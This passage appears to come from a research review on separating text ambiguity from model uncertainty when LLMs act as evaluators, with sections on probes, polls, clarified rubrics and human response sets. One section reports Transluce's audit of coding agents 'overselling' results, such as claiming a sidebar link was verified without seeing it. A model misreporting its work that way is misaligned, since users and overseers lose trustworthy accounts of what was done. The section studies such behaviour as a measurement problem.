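Let p be the model's chance of solving an ordinary problem. If it answers, its average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above 0 only when p is above 50%. Below that, "model uncertain" is the better choice. The model always loses a point for labelling a sound problem "data uncertain", so the training discourages it from attributing its own failure to the question.

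Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score in thinking mode from 33.0 to 63.5 on reasoning questions and from 48.2 to 62.7 on knowledge questions, with almost no change in accuracy. The gain on knowledge questions is more impressive because the training contained only maths. Qwen3-4B's average on reasoning questions rose from 45.9 to 61.0, but it fell to 17.3 when Ren and colleagues instead trained the model only on answerable problems. Ordinary training for correct answers can apparently make a model much worse at naming the cause of its uncertainty.

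Unlike the benchmark, the training applied the label "model uncertain" to every problem that the rewriting had made very hard, whether or not the model could solve it. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognize hard problems rather than their own limits. Investigators who use a commercial evaluator also usually can't retrain it this way.

### Asking afterwards

Ling and colleagues gave models logic items that all had a True or False answer, and asked for a reason only after a model answered "Unknown". The follow-up message asked whether the item was too difficult and the model gave up, or whether the given information was insufficient to determine any answer. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the models wrongly chose insufficient information for 94.6% to 100% of their "Unknown" answers.

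Ling and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the models can do and what they report about themselves. But there was probably no such gap for many items, because the models seem to have been able to solve only about a third of the items. "Too difficult" would have been the right explanation for most of the others. For the items the models could solve, neither explanation offered was right, because the follow-up didn't mention the option effect.

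The wording also favoured the wrong explanation. The options in the original prompt were that the hypothesis was true, false or "undetermined given the facts", so an answer of "Unknown" already meant that the facts were insufficient. Choosing the other explanation would have contradicted that answer.

Whatever produced these replies, they would be nearly useless to an investigator. Suppose that half of an evaluator's Unclear labels come from ambiguous texts. Suppose also that, when asked, it cites insufficient information for all of these and for 94.6% of the rest. Among the texts for which it cites insufficient information, the ambiguous share is:

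0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.946) = 51.4%

The investigator would have assumed 50% without asking. By contrast, judging by its scores on UA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 output "model uncertain" for at least 76% of the reasoning questions it failed. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests defining the causes in the rubric instead of asking about them after the evaluator has answered.

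### Asking only about ambiguity

An investigator could also ask the evaluator only whether the item is ambiguous, and not about its own limits. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models this about 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the clear ones, so they reported ambiguity too readily.

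GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It correctly classified roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. At those rates, it would have labeled 13% to 20% of the collection ambiguous, compared with the annotators' 57.5%. Switching evaluators could therefore greatly change the reported share of ambiguous texts even if the texts stayed the same.

Some of the over-reporting may come from how the dataset defines a clear question, which is one that has a single interpretation given a set of Wikipedia passages. A model that hasn't seen those passages may reasonably suspect other interpretations. When Su and Cardie supplied the passages, the models generally did better on clear questions, but they did no better on ambiguous ones, and some did worse. Su and Cardie conclude that models treat the presence of relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer. An evaluator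 is always given a source text, so it may overlook ambiguity for the same reason.

The same models rarely mentioned ambiguity unless asked about it. When asked only to answer the questions, they typically gave an answer in more than 95% of their responses. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When the models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited two people or things with the same name more often than people did. They less often cited unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. An evaluator can therefore correctly identify a text as ambiguous but give the wrong reason, leading the investigator to make the wrong fix.

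### The "tough call" flag

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) audits about 8,600 sessions of real work by coding agents. One behaviour it covers is overselling, where an agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. This is close to the question about misreported results in the invented study. The evaluator, Claude Opus 5, must answer Yes or No to whether the behaviour is present. It also marks whether that verdict was a tough call and whether the behaviour was severe.

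A verdict is a tough call when "the case for present and the case for absent are about equally strong". The definition has several further clauses, and they don't all concern the same cause:

| Clause | Cause |
|---|---|
| The cases for both verdicts are about equally strong | Usually text ambiguity, but possibly an evaluator that can't weigh the evidence |
| Repeated judgements would split roughly half and half | Either text ambiguity or model uncertainty |
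| The evaluator reversed its verdict while reasoning | Mainly model uncertainty |
| A stricter or more lenient reader might disagree | Text ambiguity with a vague boundary, which the rubric says is "not enough" for a flag |

The flag is therefore too broad and too narrow as a measure of text ambiguity. An evaluator that misreads a test result, notices the error and reaches an obviously correct verdict should still raise the flag. But if two careful readers differ only in how much exaggeration they tolerate, the evaluator shouldn't raise it, even though both could defend their answers.

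The rubric's example of a tough call is mostly about ambiguity. An agent added a link to a website's sidebar, deployed the code and listed "Memories nav link is in the sidebar" under "Verified working". It had never seen the sidebar, because the page was behind a login. Under the rubric, this is overselling, since the agent claimed to have verified something it couldn't see. The rubric also allows for another reading, in which "is in the sidebar" could describe the deployed code, which the agent had good reason to believe was in place.

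Transluce published no count or separate analysis of the sessions flagged as tough calls. Its charts divide sessions only by whether the behaviour was severe, present but not severe, or absent, so a flagged session apparently counts in full towards whichever verdict it received. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, 34.7% of sessions contained overselling, including 1.8% where it was severe. While developing the rubric, Transluce had a second model argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. It did not do this for the 32.9% of sessions with milder overselling, which include the sidebar example. Without a count of the flags, readers can't tell how much of the 34.7% depends on verdicts that could have gone the other way.

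Transluce's discussion describes both causes of uncertainty, which a single flag can't distinguish. Some transcripts lacked the necessary information. The researchers couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without the full codebase, and some users may have tacitly agreed to skip a review. In other cases, the answer was in the transcript but hard to find. Evaluators had difficulty with "lying by omission", such as calling work ready when the agent had never started the required review, because detecting it meant checking the entire transcript.

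A flag has an advantage over an Unclear label because the evaluator still has to choose Yes or No. If the evaluator overuses the flag just because it is available, its correct verdicts remain in the data.

### From short questions to long transcripts

Most of these experiments used short questions, whereas an evaluator labels a text it is given. The knowledge questions in UA-Bench are the least relevant, because models fail them mainly for lack of facts that a search could supply. An evaluator rarely needs such facts to label a transcript, so Gemini's 29.0 is a poor guide to how well Gemini would do that task. The maths problems are closer, since a model must decide whether it has enough information, but they are only a few sentences long. In a transcript of several hundred lines, an evaluator may miss the answer and also fail to notice that a page is missing. Ren and colleagues excluded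 such mixed cases and treated the two causes as mutually exclusive. A rubric for long texts should probably let the evaluator select more than one cause.

UA-Bench also provides little evidence about gaps in a rubric, because its questions don't come with one. The logic items from Ling and colleagues are closer to an evaluator's task, because each is a question about what follows from a given set of facts. Results were worst on these items.

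For supplied texts, there is better evidence about how sure an evaluator is than about why it is unsure. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu had six open models decide whether to flag about 1,400 prompts, statements and conversations as unsafe. Their average confidence was 94%, but they were right only 74% of the time. The confidence scores were still useful for choosing what to review. Having people check the least confident half of the items would leave an average error rate of 15% in the other half, compared with 26% for all items. The models were fairly small, and the benefit varied between them.

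An investigator can test cause labels on a small set of transcripts with clear answers. The investigator deletes the test log that settles the question from some transcripts, removes the rule that settles it from the rubric for others, and leaves the rest unchanged. The correct labels for the three groups are "Unclear: text", "Unclear: rubric" and a firm Yes or No, respectively. If the evaluator chooses "Unclear: text" about as often for complete transcripts as for those without the log, the investigator should ignore its reasons and treat all three cause labels as a plain Unclear.

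## Inferring the cause from repeated and varied judgements

An investigator can change something about the judgement and see whether the label changes too, instead of relying on the evaluator's own explanation of why it is unsure. The investigator can run the same evaluator again, poll other models, switch to a stronger one, add a rule to the rubric, or examine the model's internal state. None of these procedures can identify a cause without an assumption about how ambiguity and model uncertainty affect labels.

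Two of the invented transcripts are useful for testing a procedure, because a good one would give different results for them. The transcript with two skipped tests is ambiguous. In the other, the agent edits the login module at step 431, so the answer is Yes, but an evaluator may miss the edit.

### Running the same evaluator again

The investigator runs the evaluator ten times with the same transcript, model and prompt, and counts the labels. The rubric for this test should allow only Yes and No, because getting Unclear ten times gives no more information about why the evaluator chose it than getting it once.

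Either transcript could produce five Yes and five No labels. The split suggests model uncertainty if we assume that a model always repeats an answer it knows, but ambiguity if we assume that a model switches between readings whenever a text supports two. Both assumptions are reasonable. Ten identical labels wouldn't rule out ambiguity, because a model may choose the same reading of an ambiguous text every time.

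*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested whether repeated runs of a model can identify the texts that people disagree on. The data were 1,400 texts from 14 political science studies, with one yes/no question per study and three human coders. Seven open models labelled every text ten times. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once for 40.6% of the texts that the coders disagreed on and for 11.2% of the others. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed their labels more often when the coders disagreed, but the other four models showed no significant difference. Gemma 3-27B gave the same label all ten times for 98% of the texts that the coders disagreed on.

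Even for GPT-OSS-20B, an unstable label is weak evidence of ambiguity. The coders disagreed on 395 texts and agreed on 1,005. At the rates above, about 160 of the texts they disagreed on and 113 of those they agreed on would have unstable labels, so the coders agreed on roughly four in ten of the texts with unstable labels.

Rewording the prompt worked for more of the models. Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of the prompt by including or omitting six parts, such as the definition and the classification rules. They measured disagreement with *Gini impurity*, the same as the disagreement term in Klugmann and Kondermann's ambiguity measure, which runs from 0 (all labels match) to 0.5 (an even split). For six of the seven models, including both Gemma models, disagreement between versions was significantly higher on texts that divided the coders. However, some versions left out the definition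 or the rules, so the experiment partly tested the effect of a less complete rubric.

### Uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions

Researchers have developed many scores for how unsure a model is. Some use the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, some use the agreement among repeated answers, some combine the two, and some use the model's stated confidence. Researchers usually test these scores only on questions with one correct answer.

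Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Certainty* that scores which work well on unambiguous questions do little better than random guessing on ambiguous ones. As with the 200 Unclear transcripts, a 50/50 split between two answers can reflect the model's ignorance, or it can be exactly right because the question is ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues also proved that scores based on repeated answers or on several models are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when there is no ambiguity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) summarise this result in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*.

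To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed to know the right split for each question among its valid answers. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses one of their datasets, explains that the split comes from counting how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in large collections of text. These counts don't depend on any model's predictions, but they measure how often people write about an answer, which may differ from how many careful readers would defend it.

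*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the causes more directly, using 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out a detail needed to answer it. In the last version, for example, a question about the first football club to win three named cups refers only to "all three of those tournaments". Five models answered the questions, and the researchers calculated 16 scores for each answer. They rated each score by how well it sorted good answers from bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

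On the single-answer questions, the 16 scores had average ratings between 0.45 and 0.64. The researchers then mixed in the ambiguous questions, counting any response except a request for clarification as bad, and the ratings fell to between 0.34 and 0.45. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so for at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. This is partly because the prompt demanded a short answer and nothing else. An evaluator that can answer only Yes or No is similarly constrained.

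The two kinds of openness had opposite effects on the uncertainty scores. When a question had several valid answers, the scores rose even if the model answered correctly, because the probability was spread over those answers. When a detail was missing, the models tended to stick to one reading, so the scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The paper describes this difference as ambiguity "deflating" uncertainty, but ambiguity can still raise a score above its level for correct answers.

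For GPT-4.1, a score based on the probability of the answer's words responded about equally to ambiguity and to ignorance, so it couldn't distinguish them. The model got 511 of the 539 single-answer questions right and never asked for clarification, so 539 of its 567 bad answers in the mixed set were to ambiguous questions. In that set, the score ranked a bad answer as more uncertain than a good one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). On the single-answer questions alone, where the bad answers were simply wrong, it did so 72% of the time.

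GPT-4.1's stated confidence ranked the answers correctly 92% of the time on single-answer questions but only 66% of the time in the mixed set. The model often stated high confidence in its answers to unanswerable questions. An investigator therefore can't take a high uncertainty score as evidence of one particular cause, or a low score as evidence that the text is clear.

Newer models had similar problems. Only five scores could be calculated for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and all of them got worse when ambiguous questions were added. The best score for GPT-5.6 fell from 0.62 to 0.20, while the score based on GPT-5.4's stated confidence fell only from 0.63 to 0.58.

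### Reading the model's internal state

A single score discards most of what happens inside the model, some of which may help explain an Unclear label. An investigator can look for this information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text) as input. The investigator runs the model on texts that people have marked as ambiguous or clear, saves the activations, and trains the probe to predict the marks. The probe can then sort the texts that the evaluator labelled Unclear into ambiguous and clear ones. This requires access to the activations, which commercial providers rarely give.

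The method assumes that the probe has learned to detect ambiguity rather than something correlated with it in the training texts, such as topic or difficulty.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1-8B on AmbigQA, the collection from which Su and Cardie took their 1,000 questions. The uncertainty scores ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one only 54% or 55% of the time, compared with 71% and 73% for probes on two parts of the model's internal state. On yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, the same probes scored only 49% and 60%, and counting the distinct answers in repeated runs gave 59%. This is discouraging because these questions are closer to an evaluator's task, although the training set of only 234 questions may have been too small.

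Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used predicted ambiguity to better predict the model's errors. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only the variation in the model's answers put the chance of error at 73.8%. When predicted ambiguity was added, the figure fell to 0.0%. Yet the ambiguity classifier had barely distinguished this question from one about the number of lines in a sonnet, with ambiguity probabilities of 0.53 and 0.44.

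The classifier may also be detecting something other than ambiguity. In one comparison on AmbigQA, adding predicted ambiguity raised an error predictor's score from 0.42 to 0.51, while adding the human ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.47. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded probabilities are more useful than a yes/no label. But the classifier may also have learned to recognise hard questions, which would help it predict errors but make it a worse guide to their cause.

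### Polling several models

In a poll, the investigator gives the same text and rubric to several models, requires each to answer Yes or No, and measures the split. An investigator who infers from a split that the text is ambiguous is assuming that every model would have found the answer if there were one, while one who infers from agreement that the text is clear is assuming that the models don't share mistakes or a preference for one reading.

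Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment provides detailed evidence on polls. They chose one concept, such as gun control or moral rhetoric, from each of the 14 studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled every text, and so did the three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science. The models and researchers used the same codebooks (written coding instructions), which the researchers had put together from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5.

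The three coders had no training for the task and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the coders, was 0.869 for negative campaigning but −0.022, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. The table divides the studies into two groups of seven by how well the coders agreed. The range for models excludes Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

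| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Gini impurity among models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini impurity among models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

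Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed among themselves about three times as much on texts that split the coders as on other texts. Even so, many of the texts that split the coders had a clear majority among the models. The Gini impurity of 0.25 on these texts is roughly what results if 2 of the 13 models disagree with the rest on every text, or if the models split evenly on half the texts and agree on the other half.

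The pattern doesn't seem to come from the improvised codebooks. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise on three other studies, which had detailed codebooks written by experts, the models again disagreed more on texts that the coders disagreed about.

They also recruited 165 crowd workers online. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.24 for the first group of texts and 0.38 for the second. The workers were less reliable than the models. Their average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 studies.

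### From a split to a cause

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models disagree largely because of ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules. Purely random mistakes can't explain why disagreement is concentrated on the same texts, but difficulty can, because a long or convoluted text may confuse people and models alike. Nakamura and colleagues checked six features of the texts, including length, hedging, negation and unclear pronouns. Only length was significantly associated with disagreement among the coders, and length can make a text hard to judge without making it ambiguous. None of the six features was significantly associated with disagreement among the models.

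Labels from five specialists with doctorates in political science are better evidence for ambiguity. Two labelled 20 texts on climate security, and three labelled 20 on World Bank fiscal policy. Again, half were texts on which the models had agreed most, and half were texts on which the models had agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts but only 60% of the time on the low-agreement ones, exactly the same rates as the coders. If the low-agreement texts had been hard only because the coders lacked subject knowledge, the specialists should have agreed on them more often than the coders did.

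But the coders didn't disagree about every contested text. When three people split on a yes/no question, one pair in three still agrees. An agreement rate of 60% over the 20 contested texts therefore means that the coders were unanimous on 8 and split on 12:

(8 + 12 × 1/3) / 20 = 0.60

An investigator who called all 20 texts ambiguous might have been wrong about the 8 on which all three readers agreed. But three readers are too few to tell. If the whole population of readers is split evenly between two answers on a text, three of them will still agree by chance a quarter of the time. That would produce about 5 unanimous texts out of 20, so most of the 8 may have been ambiguous.

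Checking which models dissent can help identify the cause of a disagreement. Gini impurity doesn't show this, because it gives the small Mistral 7B the same weight as Claude Opus 4.6. If the small models answer No to the step-431 transcript and the large ones answer Yes, the transcript is probably hard rather than ambiguous. If the strongest models split over the skipped tests, and each can justify its answer from the text and the rubric, ambiguity is more likely. Nakamura and colleagues recommend excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its dissent may only reflect limited ability.

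Excluding weak models doesn't help if the strong ones share a blind spot, and they may, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They could then split as evenly over the step-431 transcript as over the skipped tests. The specialists' labels provide a limited check on this. On the texts where the models agreed most, they matched the specialists 90% of the time, as did the coders. But these were the easiest texts, so they were the least likely to reveal a shared blind spot.

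Ambiguity collapse can also affect a whole panel. If every model answers No to the skipped-tests transcript, the poll will make the transcript look clear. This is a real risk, since the models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost always chose one reading without mentioning that there were others.

### Switching to a stronger model

An investigator can also pass the Unclear transcripts to a more capable model. If the stronger model returns Yes or No, the investigator attributes the first model's Unclear to model uncertainty. If it also returns Unclear, the investigator attributes the label to ambiguity in the text. This inference assumes that the stronger model finds the answer whenever there is one and returns Unclear whenever there isn't.

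Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used an early form of this method on next-word prediction. A model may be unsure how to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks a piece of knowledge, but unsure what follows "Vänern is" because many words would fit. They compared small models with much larger ones, such as LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 65B. If the small model was unsure and the large one was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If both were unsure, they treated the uncertainty as inherent in the text, although they acknowledged that the large model also had gaps in its knowledge.

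They also trained probes on the small model to predict when the large one would be confident. The probes ranked cases correctly more than 90% of the time on text like their training data, and more than 80% of the time on other kinds such as computer code. These results are impressive, but the large model's confidence is only a stand-in for whether the text has one right continuation. Both LLaMA models are also very weak by current standards.

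Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They inserted one of the model's own candidate answers into the prompt and asked again, expecting a model that lacked knowledge to adopt the answer more readily than one facing many valid continuations. The method had some success. The equivalent for an evaluator would be to suggest a label and see whether the evaluator accepts it, but some evaluators may accept the suggestion whatever the cause of their uncertainty.

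Today's stronger models are more likely to find an answer when one exists, but they may be no better at detecting when none does. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the smallest model, Llama 3.1-8B, requested clarification most often, while the much larger Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 never did. A stronger model that answers No to the skipped-tests transcript may therefore only have picked one of several possible readings.

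The investigator should therefore ask the stronger model to cite its evidence, and have a person check it. The evidence in the step-431 transcript is enough to answer the question, but the model cannot cite a rule for whether the skipped tests count.

### Settling the suspected ambiguity

The most direct test is to remove the suspected ambiguity and see whether the evaluator's uncertainty disappears. The investigator writes each competing reading as a rule and runs the evaluator once with each rule added to the rubric. If the evaluator gives firm but different labels under different rules, the label depended on the missing rule. If it is still uncertain under every rule, the uncertainty has another cause.

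These invented probabilities of Yes show the difference:

| Transcript | Rule: skipped tests count as passed | Rule: skipped tests do not count as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two skipped tests | 5% | 95% |
| Failed tests after step 431 | 50% | 50% |

Both transcripts average 50%, so a single score would not distinguish them. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) turned this idea into a measure by combining a model's predictions under different clarifications of the input. It counts disagreement between these predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas researchers who poll several models usually attribute disagreement between the models to epistemic uncertainty.

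The method assumes that a careful reader could accept each clarification and that the list leaves out no important reading. An unreasonable clarification can make a clear text look ambiguous. For example, the rule "treat the test run at step 112 as the final one" would change the label of the step-431 transcript, but it contradicts the text. Similarly, if a transcript breaks off before the tests finish, the investigator can invent one ending in which they pass and another in which they fail, but both have to fit everything already in the transcript.

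A list with only two readings may also be too short. The 575 ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie studied had 2,460 specific versions, or about 4.3 each. A language model can draft the list, but a person should check it. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5 did the reverse task, turning clear questions into ambiguous ones, and human annotators had to edit or reject 41% of the results.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of clearer rules across a whole study of the advice US officials gave their leaders in Cold War crises. The coders had agreed poorly on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, with an alpha of 0.27. The researchers wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When everyone labelled the same 100 texts again, alpha among the coders rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also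 agreed better with the coders, several reaching 0.54 to 0.64.

The coders' improvement is weak evidence because they had written the new codebook and seen the texts before. Nakamura and colleagues randomly gave crowd workers, who had done neither, either the old or the new codebook for the same 20 texts. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The workers with the new codebook also agreed with the coders more often (66% versus 60%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison had only 22 workers and covered a single study. Still, given the random assignment, the old rules probably caused some of the disagreement.

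Clearer rules did not help every model. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less with the coders under the new codebook, perhaps because they couldn't apply its longer instructions consistently. If an evaluator stays undecided after the investigator adds a rule, it may be failing to apply the rule correctly. Repeating the test with a stronger model would help show whether that is the problem.

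## Using several human readers as the reference

Investigators usually check an evaluator by having one trusted person label a sample of the same texts and counting how often the two agree. This works when the texts have clear answers, but on an ambiguous text, a single human label can make a good evaluator look wrong.

Suppose the person answers No to the transcript with two skipped tests. An evaluator that answers Yes or Unclear then appears to be wrong, even though Yes is as defensible as No and Unclear is the best available label. The person's answer doesn't show whether they also considered Yes reasonable, or whether the next person would have chosen Yes.

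If ten people label the transcript and four answer Yes, the investigator can see that readers disagree about it. The split also limits any evaluator's agreement with those readers to 60%, because no answer can match more than six of the ten labels.

A single reader can reveal ambiguity if the rubric asks for a response set (every option the reader considers reasonable) instead of one label. But one reader may miss an interpretation, as each rater did with "Cheesehead". Response sets from several readers are therefore the most informative reference.

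### Disagreement, carelessness and forced choice

Readers may give different labels because they interpret the text differently, because some of them are careless, or because a forced choice makes them leave out an answer they also accept. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of their paper on response sets, model these causes in sequence:

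1. Each reader has a *stable response set*, which contains the options that the reader would consistently endorse when working carefully. Let θ be the shares of readers with each set.
2. Lapses of attention change some of these sets. A matrix E gives the probability of each reported set for each stable set.
3. A forced choice reduces each reported set to one label. A matrix F gives the probability of each label for each reported set.

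The shares of forced-choice labels are then F × E × θ. These invented numbers for the skipped-tests transcript show how much the last two steps can change:

| | {Yes} | {No} | {Yes, No} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Reported response sets | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose that 20% of careful readers would accept only Yes, 30% only No, and 50% both. One in five of those who would accept both overlooks the case for Yes and reports only No. If a quarter of the rest choose Yes when forced to pick one answer, the final labels are 30% Yes and 70% No. An investigator who sees only these labels would conclude that the answer is fairly clearly No, although 70% of careful readers consider Yes reasonable.

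Asking for response sets removes the effect of the forced choice but not of carelessness. As Lail points out, an investigator with only one label per reader for each item can't tell real disagreement from a reader's own inconsistency. To separate them, the investigator needs some readers to label the same texts again.

If a panel splits 80/20 on a transcript, asking the same readers to label it again can help show why. If the transcript is clear and every reader has a 20% chance of making a mistake each time, a reader will repeat the first answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If a fifth of the readers firmly hold a different interpretation, nearly everyone will repeat their first answer. The result can still mislead, because careful people also waver over borderline cases and a person can make the same mistake twice. Asking readers to point to the passage and the rule that support their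 answer helps with both problems.

### Choosing an evaluator by forced-choice agreement

Forced choices can also lead an investigator to pick the wrong evaluator, as in this example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues. Each evaluator's percentages come from running it many times on the same text.

| | {Yes} | {No} | {Yes, No} | Choice when both seem reasonable | Forced labels (Yes / No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
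| Human readers | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% / 60% |
| Evaluator A | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% / 60% |
| Evaluator B | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% / 50% |

Evaluator A reproduces the human readers' forced labels exactly, but only because two differences between it and the readers cancel out. An investigator who compares forced labels will choose A, even though Evaluator B interprets the text just as the readers do and differs only in how it breaks ties.

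Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They ranked the models by various measures of agreement with human ratings, then checked how well the top-ranked model under each measure decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is. Models chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than models chosen by agreement on response sets. In one comparison they highlight, the best evaluator, o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard forced-choice method.

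For both jobs, an output counts as having the property if the share of readers who include that answer in their response sets reaches a chosen threshold. Let s be the share of readers who choose Yes when forced, and let g be the share of the remaining readers who also consider Yes reasonable. Then:

share who consider Yes reasonable = s + g × (1 − s)

If s and g are both 30%, the share is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51%. With a threshold of 50%, the output counts as a Yes under response sets but a No under forced choices. If 100 of the 1,000 invented transcripts divided readers this way, the two methods' prevalence estimates would differ by 10 percentage points.

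The models differed widely in g. For the fluency of summaries, estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, so some models that answered "not fluent" would often have accepted "fluent" too, while others rarely would. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

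These results depend on an assumption about how people resolve ties. The existing datasets contained only forced human choices, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the readers' response sets by trying different values of g, over the range they had measured in the models. The 31% therefore shows how badly forced-choice agreement can mislead if people resolve ties in these ways, but real readers may do so more or less often.

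The comparison also favours response sets by design. It uses the same reconstructed sets as the reference both to rank the models and to judge their work. That is fair if the investigator wants to count texts for which enough readers would accept a Yes, but an investigator who wants each reader's single best answer has less reason to prefer response sets.

People who already have forced-choice labels don't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 pairs of ratings, in which a reader gives both a forced choice and a response set for the same item. The investigator can use these pairs to estimate g and then adjust the rest of the data. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing g exactly. However, the simulation used a single value of g for every item in a task, whereas real readers may be much more willing to accept a second answer for some texts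 than for others.

### Dividing errors between the task and the model

Extra readers can also help estimate how many of an evaluator's errors come from the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, start with texts that have agreed reference labels. They give the evaluator's instructions to two people who had no part in creating those labels. The researchers take these people's error rate against the reference labels as a sign of how ambiguous the task is.

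They tried this on four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark. Two education graduate students each labelled 40 texts per task independently, with no time limit and in batches of 20 to reduce fatigue. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 texts per task.

Xu and colleagues separate *boundary errors*, which are one category away from the reference label, from *conceptual errors*, which are at least two away. For each type, let h be the human error rate and m the model's. They divide m into two parts:

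- errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)
- errors due to the model = m × m / (h + m)

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on every task. The part of the error due to the task changed by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from the part due to the model. Better prompts had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models and better prompts reduce the model's own errors but can't remove the ambiguity of a task.

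That may be true, but the formula would tend to give this result anyway. Here is what happens when the human error rate stays at 20% and the model improves:

| Model's error rate | Due to the task | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

When the error rate falls from 40% to 20%, the formula attributes 16.7 of the 20 percentage points to the model, whichever texts it improved on, even if all of them were ambiguous. The part due to the task shrinks to 4% when the model makes few errors, so it isn't a fixed floor either.

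The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model err on the same texts. Suppose people and the model each mislabel 20 of 100 transcripts. If both mislabel 18 of the same transcripts, something about those transcripts probably causes the errors. If they share only two, the model's errors probably have another cause. In both cases the formula assigns 10 errors to the task and 10 to the model.

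When a new reader disagrees with the reference label, the reader may be wrong, or the text may be ambiguous and both answers defensible. The human error rate counts both cases as errors, although Xu and colleagues tried to limit mistakes by choosing readers with relevant training and giving them plenty of time. The rate is also imprecise because the main results use only 20 texts per task. If a reader errs on 6 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's error rate runs from about 12% to 54%.

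Some evidence suggests that the human errors reflect real difficulty. After labelling, both readers ranked the four tasks by how clear the categories were, and they made more errors of the corresponding type on the tasks they found less clear. But either unclear categories or hard texts could produce this pattern.

The teacher-reply results show that a high human error rate doesn't establish a limit on the evaluator. The new readers matched the reference labels least often on this task, yet 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that examples help clarify the boundaries between categories. The examples may also have taught the model the original labellers' habits, which would raise agreement without making its answers any more defensible.

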